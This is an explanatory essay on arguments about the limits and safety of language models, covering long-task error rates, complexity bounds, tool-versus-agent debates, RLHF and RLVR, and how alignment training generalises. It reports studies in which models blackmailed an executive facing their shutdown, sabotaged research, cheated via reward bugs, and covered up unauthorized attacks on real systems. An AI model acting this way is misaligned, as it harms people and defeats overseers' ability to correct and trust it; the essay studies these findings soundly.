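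A checker can also keep errors out of the final product. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps, a checker catches 99% of those errors, and the system retries each rejected step. About one accepted step in 10,000 is then wrong, and the length at which half of all attempts fail rises from 69 steps to nearly 7,000. Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Miranda proposes measuring how success varies with length in such systems, to see whether LeCun's formula fits better than one that allows for recovery from errors, but has not yet reported results.

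### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers have used the Tower of Hanoi to test how well language models carry out long chains of steps. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

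In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Samy Bengio and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They usually solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

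The growing number of moves explains part of this collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solved five disks 90% of the time would solve eight disks 42% of the time and ten disks 3% of the time, even if it handled each move equally well. The format of the test also contributed. Alex Lawsen, who published a reply that month, found that models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. A model that can write and run such a program doesn't need to list the moves itself.

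Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accepted the rule that language models must produce every move, but changed the system around them. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of the model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Using fresh calls keeps the model's earlier output from filling up its context, which makes it less reliable in a single long answer. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. Before counting a vote, it discards any response that is badly formatted or longer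 than 750 tokens, because such responses tend to occur when the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

For the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, Meyerson and colleagues give the probability that the vote picks the correct move. If each vote is correct with probability p, it is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The probability of completing s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. With p = 99% and the full 1,048,575 steps, the formula gives:

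| Lead required (k) | Chance of finishing with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first answer) | less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰ |
| 2 | less than 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 3 | about 34% |
| 4 | about 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes only about a third more calls. The lead a system needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would need a lead of only six for a 99% chance of success. In the actual run, the model erred on about one step in 1,000, and a lead of three was enough.

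LeCun's formula still holds for MAKER if n is the number of moves and e is the error rate per move after voting. But applying his argument to systems would be a mistake if it assumed that the model alone determines e. MAKER used more computation to reduce e to about a millionth of the model's own error rate.

However, the experimenters gave MAKER its strategy and decided what counted as one step. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, so the result doesn't show whether a language model can work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. Splitting the task into single moves also keeps the voting affordable. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two calls would seldom agree on all of them, and at a 1% error rate the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

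Voting also requires errors to be mostly uncorrelated. If the model gives a certain wrong answer more often than the right one on some step, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. With p = 40% and a lead of three, the correct move wins only 23% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and found no step on which both runs failed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a model with a consistent error on one step in 10,000 would pass such a check 37% of the time, and would then meet about 100 of those steps in the full puzzle. The full run is better evidence for this puzzle, although one of its steps took 18 rounds of voting to settle. In a job such as legal research, many copies of a model could make the same mistake, and voting would not reveal it.

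### How long a task agents can complete

Few jobs divide into steps as neatly as this puzzle. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses a broader measure. It times human experts on various software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half of the time. In March 2025, METR estimated this length at about an hour for the best public model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, it estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide range of 6 to 98 hours because few of its tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Developers have released stronger models since.

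The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's 2025 data fit a simple model quite well, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. So the exponential formula may describe how one agent's success falls as tasks get longer, even though agents can correct some of their own errors. It was a poor forecast of how later agents would do, because the chance of failure per minute was halving about every seven months.

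In 2026 LeCun still considers language models useful but a dead end on the way to human-level AI. His main reasons now are that text contains too little about the physical world and that language models do not plan properly. MAKER, whose designers supplied its plan, is not evidence against either. But LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive by another route and is trying to build it. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. Anyone who cites him as a reason not to worry about advanced AI must also assume that he and everyone else working on alternatives will fail.

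### The work done in one forward pass

Another kind of argument is based on the number of operations a model performs rather than on its errors. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) start from attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes on the order of N²·d operations. The number of operations depends on the length of the prompt, not on how hard the question is. The small model Llama-3.2-3B, for example, performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more computation than the model performs.

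They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that for any limit on running time, some problems are unsolvable by any program within the limit but solvable with substantially more time. This gives good support to the premise that some tasks are too big for one forward pass.

However, N²·d is a poor guide to where the limit lies for a particular model. For 17 tokens in Llama-3.2-3B, it gives less than a million operations, but Sikka and Sikka measured over 100,000 times as many. Most of the computation on a short prompt is multiplication by the model's weights, which their formula leaves out because it matters less as prompts get longer.

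The more serious problem is that the paper applies a limit on one forward pass to a whole agent. Its theorem is that a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when the prompt contains a task above that limit. But an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 forward passes. An agent can also give the task to an ordinary program, and a model that cannot do a task may decline it.

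One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is checking whether a proposed route through a number of cities is the shortest. For 20 cities, comparing it with every alternative would mean examining about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Sikka and Sikka don't let the checker use bounds or heuristics, which is a large restriction because specialised programs use bounds to discard huge numbers of routes at once. In 2006, researchers used one of these programs to prove which route through 85,900 points is the shortest. An agent with access to such a program can easily check a 20-city route.

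Sikka and Sikka concede much of this in their discussion. They write that their results concern individual language models, that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and that developers are working on composite systems to reduce the limitations. Since nearly every agent is a composite system, little of the theorem's claim about agents seems to remain.

They are more doubtful about reasoning models. Their first reason is that each pass of a reasoning model has the same limit as before. This cannot be enough, because a computer chip also does a small, bounded amount of work in each cycle and completes long computations by running for many cycles. Their second reason is that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. That is a better argument, but it depends on a budget that a developer or customer can raise. They also cite the collapse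 in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments, but four months later MAKER solved a far larger version of the puzzle using calls that were each subject to the same limit.

### What a chain of thought adds

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have worked out more exactly what a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) proves that a transformer that answers in one forward pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, provided it has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with limited precision. TC⁰ contains the functions that networks of threshold units, like those in a perceptron, can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Like the theorems about perceptrons, the result holds for every setting of the weights.

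Keeping track of things that move around shows what this limit means in practice. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two positions at a time:

| Instruction | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

A model that writes out each row needs only the previous row and the current instruction to produce the new one. Each step requires the same small computation, so a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of swaps.

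A model that has to give the final order immediately must combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can save time by working in pairs, combining the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combining the results. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. A model with a fixed number of layers will eventually run out of layers as the number of swaps grows, but a model with more layers can handle more swaps. In a 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can do tasks of this kind if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved the same for finding whether two points in a network are connected, which is close to the problem that Minsky thought would need thousands of layers.

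A single pass certainly stays within TC⁰, but nobody has proved that tracking five cups is impossible with a fixed number of layers. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class which contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰. If so, tracking five cups is one of them, but nobody has proved this.

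In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the limit changes with the number of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can do any task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, including the cups, which have 120 possible orders. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include sorting, finding shortest paths and nearly everything else computers do routinely.

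The results about chains of thought establish that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Even a model that has learned the right procedure can make mistakes. If it gets one row in 1,000 wrong, about 63% of its 1,000-row chains will contain an error, so writing the steps out removes the limit set by the number of layers but lets errors accumulate again. MAKER deals with both problems by writing down the position after every move and taking a vote on it. Some safety researchers hope to monitor models by reading their written steps, partly because models depend on those steps for long computations.

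### Limits that rest on unproved mathematics

The belief that five cups are too many for a single pass depends on a conjecture that has not been refuted. In October 2026, AI systems refuted conjectures that other claimed limits depended on.

The most famous of these concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps. The strong version is that for every ε above zero, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where each condition has k parts, in only 2^((1−ε)n) steps,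 so exhaustive search is close to the best possible method.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. This refutes both hypotheses, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

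The strong hypothesis mattered to language models because of a problem called orthogonal vectors. The problem is to decide, given two lists of N vectors made of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never both have a 1 in the same place. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons. To turn k-SAT into this problem, we split the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. We write each assignment as a vector with a place for every condition and a 1 wherever the assignment fails to meet that condition by itself. If a vector from one half shares no 1s with a vector from the other, their two assignments together meet every condition.

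With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps. The strong hypothesis ruled out solving k-SAT that fast, so it also ruled out any substantial improvement on checking every pair. k-SAT now has an even faster algorithm, so such an improvement would no longer lead to a contradiction.

In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song asked whether an algorithm could closely approximate attention over n tokens without comparing every pair. When the numbers in the vectors that the model compares are small enough, they found an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to n. When the numbers can grow as fast as the square root of log n, they proved that no algorithm can do this in n^(2−q) steps, for any fixed q above zero, if the strong hypothesis is true.

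That lower bound has lost its original support, as has a similar 2023 result by Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues, which used the same assumption to show that self-attention must take quadratic time. Alman and Song's fast algorithm and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about TC⁰ do not depend on the hypothesis, so both still stand. Sikka and Sikka's argument is also unaffected, because it needs only an upper limit on the work that a standard transformer does, and the refuted hypothesis was a reason to think that nobody could do the same work faster.

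A lower bound that has lost its support may still be true, as Fortnow points out. The natural replacement is to assume directly that orthogonal vectors has no substantially faster algorithm. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that this conjecture is still open, because the reduction runs only from k-SAT to orthogonal vectors, so a fast algorithm for k-SAT does not give one for orthogonal vectors. Alman and Song's proof starts from a problem about finding approximate nearest neighbours, and Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that a problem of this kind is as hard as orthogonal vectors. Alman and Song's bound should therefore still hold under the weaker conjecture.

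One of the main reasons to believe that conjecture used to be its connection with the strong hypothesis. The best known algorithm still improves only slightly on checking every pair, and Chukhin proves, without any unproved assumption, that no substantial improvement is possible for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, at least when the vectors are moderately long. But the proof covers only this restricted kind of computation, and a new algorithm could use another kind.

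Similar conjectures have fared badly recently. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two of them three weeks before the exponential time hypotheses were refuted. One held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, but the new algorithm takes n^1.9992. Alman, whose attention bound depended on a conjecture of the same type, also worked on that paper. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier about why he believed these conjectures. His main evidence was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. The same evidence supports the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but it is weaker now that AI systems can also search for algorithms.

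Many other results that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis can use an older and weaker assumption instead. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1990 hypothesis which, in its equivalent form for 3-SAT, rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms are not that fast. Many lower bounds still hold under this assumption with slightly smaller exponents, but it cannot support a quadratic bound like Alman and Song's, because a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a k-SAT algorithm that takes 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, which the 1990 hypothesis allows.

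None of these refutations makes a language model faster today. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in any computer's memory. If someone found an attention algorithm that took n^1.9992 steps, it would save about 1% of the work on a million tokens, even ignoring its overheads. Engineers who want to process long texts with less computation have other options, such as state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. Alman and Song's bound never covered those designs, because it applies only to algorithms that closely approximate attention.

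## Testing claims that a system is harmless by nature: tools, predictors and imitators

Some people expect AI to become very capable but remain harmless because they see it as a tool that answers questions, a program that only predicts text, or an imitator that picks up human values along with human language. Each description fits some real design, so their argument depends on whether developers keep to that design and what they add to it.

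### Tools that only answer questions

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that warned about advanced AI. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. He thought such a program has no reason to trick anyone, because it is not trying to maximise anything.

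*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply by Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, quotes the argument at length. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that because programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all software, even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, could run as a tool. He added that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

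The reassurance comes from having a person decide whether to carry out the action the system calculates. Karnofsky was right that calculating an action and carrying it out can be separated, but if one programmer can replace "carry out the action" with "display it", another can change it back. Developers do this when they turn a language model into an agent.

Branwen argued that developers would have strong reasons to make the change, one of which is speed. Suppose an AI spends nine minutes on a task and a person spends one minute approving the result. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. If a later AI does its part 100 times faster, the task takes about 65 seconds, and the person accounts for 60 of them. Removing the person would then make the task 12 times faster, so developers are more tempted to do it as the AI improves.

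His other reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at finding answers. A program that chooses its own actions can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard case and which experiment to try next. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that were not in the human games. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and it does not address safety. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

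His prediction about what people would want has held up well. OpenAI launched its Dots assistants in September 2026 for customers paying $100 a month, and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the customer connects. They compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. Computing costs had held Dots back, but OpenAI said one of its newer models handles the more challenging everyday tasks for about a seventh of the cost of an earlier one.

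People can still use a chatbot as a tool by checking its answers before acting on them. This protects them only if they do check, and Branwen points out that people check less as they come to trust a system. Even Google Maps changes traffic across a city when enough drivers follow it. Now that agents have succeeded, nobody can dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe on the grounds that AI only gives advice, though their success does not prove that they will cause one.

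### Programs that only predict text

Another common reassurance is that a language model only predicts the next word, so it has no goals and therefore won't pursue anything harmful. This is close to true of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. What the model learns then doesn't depend on how people respond to its output, so pretraining does not reward it for persuading or deceiving a reader.

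Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have written it. The model writes a whole answer, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests.

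RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Write P(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, r(y) for the answer's score and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to

P(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

An answer that the pretrained model would never give has P(y) = 0, so it stays impossible after training. But if the pretrained model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer scores 7β higher than every alternative, the trained model gives it about half the time. If the developer halves the penalty, the model gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

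The claim about prediction therefore still holds as a claim about where most of a model's abilities come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, imagines a model whose chance of proving a hard theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. Measured in tenfold increases, pretraining supplies 95% of the improvement (Byrnes puts the share at 99%). But the last two stages turn a model that almost always fails into one worth using. They could also turn a harmful behaviour that the pretrained model shows only occasionally into a frequent one.

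A model can also do harm even if reinforcement learning has not given it a goal. People write a lot about characters who want things, so a good predictor has to work out what those characters would do next. When the model runs as an agent, that prediction becomes an action. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, AI models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him.

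*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in this test. It found no sign that training after pretraining had taught them to do so, and concluded that the safety training had left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining. The model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail was a kind of prediction, but it would still have harmed a real executive.

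A more careful version of the reassurance covers only systems that purely imitate. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, starting from the observation that other kinds of algorithm might. The title names the kind of system covered, which makes it easy to check whether the claim applies to a product. If developers have also trained a commercial model by rewarding it for results, it is no longer purely an imitator, so the paper's conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

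### Models that learn human values from human text

A more optimistic argument is that language models may have something like goals, but that these would probably be mostly human ones. Karnofsky's 2023 essay *Success without dignity* describes one version. A large amount of pretraining might give an AI humanlike concepts, including the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes it will do. A relatively small amount of reinforcement learning could then be enough to point the AI at that concept. The argument assumes a design with a lot of pretraining and not much reinforcement learning.

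Byrnes thinks this kind of optimism was broadly justified for language models before RLVR but would fail for the AI he expects to replace them. Pretraining directly trains a model to write what people write in a given context. People do not learn this way. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but she joins the queue only if she wants some or wants to fit in. Byrnes thinks such desires ultimately come from the brain's own reward signals.

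Byrnes expects AGI to work more like a brain. It would learn how the world works and plan its actions to obtain reward, somewhat like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without being told the rules. Such an AI could learn everything about kindness without becoming kind, just as a hunter can understand that an animal wants to escape without wanting it to. Its desires would come from a reward function written by programmers, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the AI care about people.

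His argument also applies in part to language models. Suppose that of every 100 ways a pretrained model might behave, 60 are reliably kind, one is kind until the model would benefit from betrayal, and 39 are rude or incoherent. RLHF removes most of the 39, but it cannot separate the 60 from the one because they look the same in training. The ratio stays at 60 to 1, so a well-behaved chatbot is usually as kind as it seems. RLVR rewards success by any means, so it can shift the ratio towards the one if cheating sometimes succeeds. Developers therefore weaken the basis for optimism whenever they rely more on reinforcement learning and less on imitation, even if they never build anything like a brain.

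Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in the comments under Byrnes's post. He thinks RLHF, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control (ways of limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) would carry over to a system like MuZero. He also expects a new paradigm to arrive gradually. Developers could use language models as components of the new systems, and would build weaker versions before a full AGI. Byrnes, by contrast, expects very little warning.

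A gradual change would give researchers more time to notice that a system was losing its human-like values, but it would not preserve those values. Greenblatt accepts this, writing that a transition can be continuous even if the systems at either end differ substantially in important respects. His point about components gives more support to the optimists. Some of a language model's human habits may survive if it still does the planning in a new system, but they may have little effect on what the system does if the model only describes the world to another part that chooses plans by expected reward.

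In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that many alignment researchers agree, when asked directly, that AI may change greatly before it becomes superintelligent, but answer every other question as if it won't. They are making a coverage assumption that they would reject if they saw it written down. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is an exception. He writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he is still very worried about future ones.

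The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis went further in 2023, arguing that current models provide almost no data about how to align AGI. He thought the optimists and the pessimists could both be right, because they were describing different classes of system. He believed that language models trained as they were in 2023 would be safe at any size because they could not secretly plot to achieve a goal, and that for the same reason they would never make great discoveries. He feared that someone would remove this limit with a seemingly minor change and go on believing that language models are safe.

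Greenblatt replied that language models might automate research while doing their planning in readable text, and that careful experiments on current models could reveal a good deal about later ones. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have been too strong, but maintained that the limits of current models need not apply to AGI.

Later events cast doubt on his view that the two limits are the same. Claude helped refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that such models can't make great discoveries. Ruthenis could reply that his claim covered only the training methods of 2023, and that developers have since added far more reinforcement learning. But then his assurance of safety doesn't cover current models either. Alternatively, a model may be able to make such discoveries without the secret planning he feared, in which case capability and danger are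 less tightly linked than he thought. The discovery alone doesn't settle which explanation is true.

### How far alignment training carries over

Even without a new paradigm, a developer can move a model outside the conditions its safety training covered. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That kind of training had been enough when people mostly talked to models, but the blackmail tests showed that it was not enough once the models could act.

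The researchers tried several ways of closing it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three fictional tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in situations much like the tests (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
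| The same kind of situation, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last set looks least like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while the examples modelled on the tests did not. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very unlike the tests, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so the blackmail score alone made it look safer than it was.

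How well the advice examples worked depended heavily on how the researchers made them. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

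These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. Byrnes worries about what happens under heavy rewards for success, which the experiment did not test. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encouraged cheating.

Examples of good behaviour do not determine which values a model learns from them. Before alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets of documents, each discussing a different specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

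By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team was describing the overall record less hopefully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. This is compatible with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, who selected the methods that carried over best from the many they tried. Some alignment training does carry over to very different situations, but a developer has to test for that rather than infer it from good behaviour in familiar ones.

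### Alarms that assume a utility maximiser

Arguments that AI is dangerous can depend on one implementation too. Many early ones were about a machine that has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and always chooses the action with the highest expected number. Almost any such machine has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach higher-scoring outcomes. The argument applies to all advanced AI only with the further premise that every sufficiently powerful AI will be a machine of this kind.

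Critics say that language models have removed the basis for these warnings. In a typical warning, an AI obeys an instruction to make paperclips so literally that it destroys humanity to build factories. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, the researcher Matthew Barnett observed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He took this as evidence that getting an AI to identify human values is easier than people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had suggested. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care.

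Barnett's evidence comes from a model that learned common sense from human text, so, like the alarm he was answering, it covers only one kind of system. Programs that learn from a coded reward, without human text, have often been absurdly literal. One playing Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Language models have started to behave in similar ways as developers train them on results, and Byrnes notes that early RLVR environments had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating. Barnett limited his forecast to AI of the near future, but people who treat the literal-minded machine as a joke about AI in general have dropped that limit.

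Another criticism does not depend on language models. The usual argument that powerful AI will maximise utility starts with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If he pays a penny each time he swaps his pizza for one he prefers, after three swaps he has his original pizza back and is three pence poorer. According to the argument, an agent that avoids such waste must behave as if it had a consistent utility function.

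Byrnes objects that this begs the question by assuming that the customer cares only about which pizza he ends up with. A rude customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth could make the same swaps and get what he wants. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the related point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that scores that exact sequence of actions 1 and everything else 0. Karnofsky had said much the same about Google Maps in 2012. These objections do not depend on the existence of language models.

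They disprove the claim that every powerful AI must be a pure maximiser of future outcomes, but an AI could be dangerous without being one. Byrnes expects any superintelligence to care about the future to some extent, because wanting a distant result is a good way to achieve it. He thinks it could also have preferences about how it acts, which might keep it from seizing power. But he also thinks training could favour pure maximisers, at least with today's standard reward functions.

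A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that an AI's preferences about its own actions would last, because an AI that objects only to killing people itself might build a successor without that objection. An AI that wants people to stay alive, by contrast, has a reason to build successors that want the same. Byrnes answered that an AI might want people to remain in control at every moment. That preference would give it a reason to build successors that share it, and would also rule out taking power now and handing it back later. He offered this as a toy example, and nobody has yet shown how to train such a preference into an AI that learns mainly from reward.

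## Checking the assumption that a released model does not change

A safety test measures how a model behaves on the day of the test. The result is evidence about the product people use because developers normally stop training before the test and release the same weights that passed. In the two-premise form, premise 1 is that the tested model behaved well, and the coverage assumption is that the released model is still the tested one.

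### What depends on fixed weights

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Current safety methods rely completely on the weights staying frozen, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). To improve a model, a company trains a new version separately and can test it before release, so each test result stays valid until the next version. Companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders mostly have to rely on them to say when a new version has been released.

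Several other practices depend on the same assumption. If a government institute tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its report applies only to products with the same weights. So does a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. Investigators also rely on the assumption when they use version names to work out which model caused an incident. A one-time audit is of little use if the audited model soon changes.

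Developers also filter out training data that could help someone do serious harm. A model with fixed weights can still read such material during a conversation, but can absorb and combine only a limited amount that way. An agent that continues to learn could pick up the missing knowledge after release, one document at a time. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, describes this as losing a "last-mover advantage", because until now safety measures have come last and no later training could undo them.

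### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that her team has stopped using a library. The assistant can take this into account until the session ends. It can also write a note to read in later sessions, or a training procedure can use the correction to adjust the model's weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues treat these as three levels of continual learning in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Here, the term covers only the last two, in which the lesson persists after the session.

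A model's output depends on its weights and on the text it is given. Testers hold the weights fixed and try a sample of texts, so the value of their results depends on what has changed since:

| Where the system keeps the lesson | What changes | What the original tests still show |
|---|---|---|
| The current session | The text the model is reading, until the session ends | How the model behaves at the start of any session, and later in a session if testers tried long ones |
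| An external memory | The text the model reads in later sessions | How the model behaves with an empty memory, or with memories like those in the tests |
| The weights | The model itself | How an earlier model behaved, which is evidence about the current one only if the updates preserve that behaviour |

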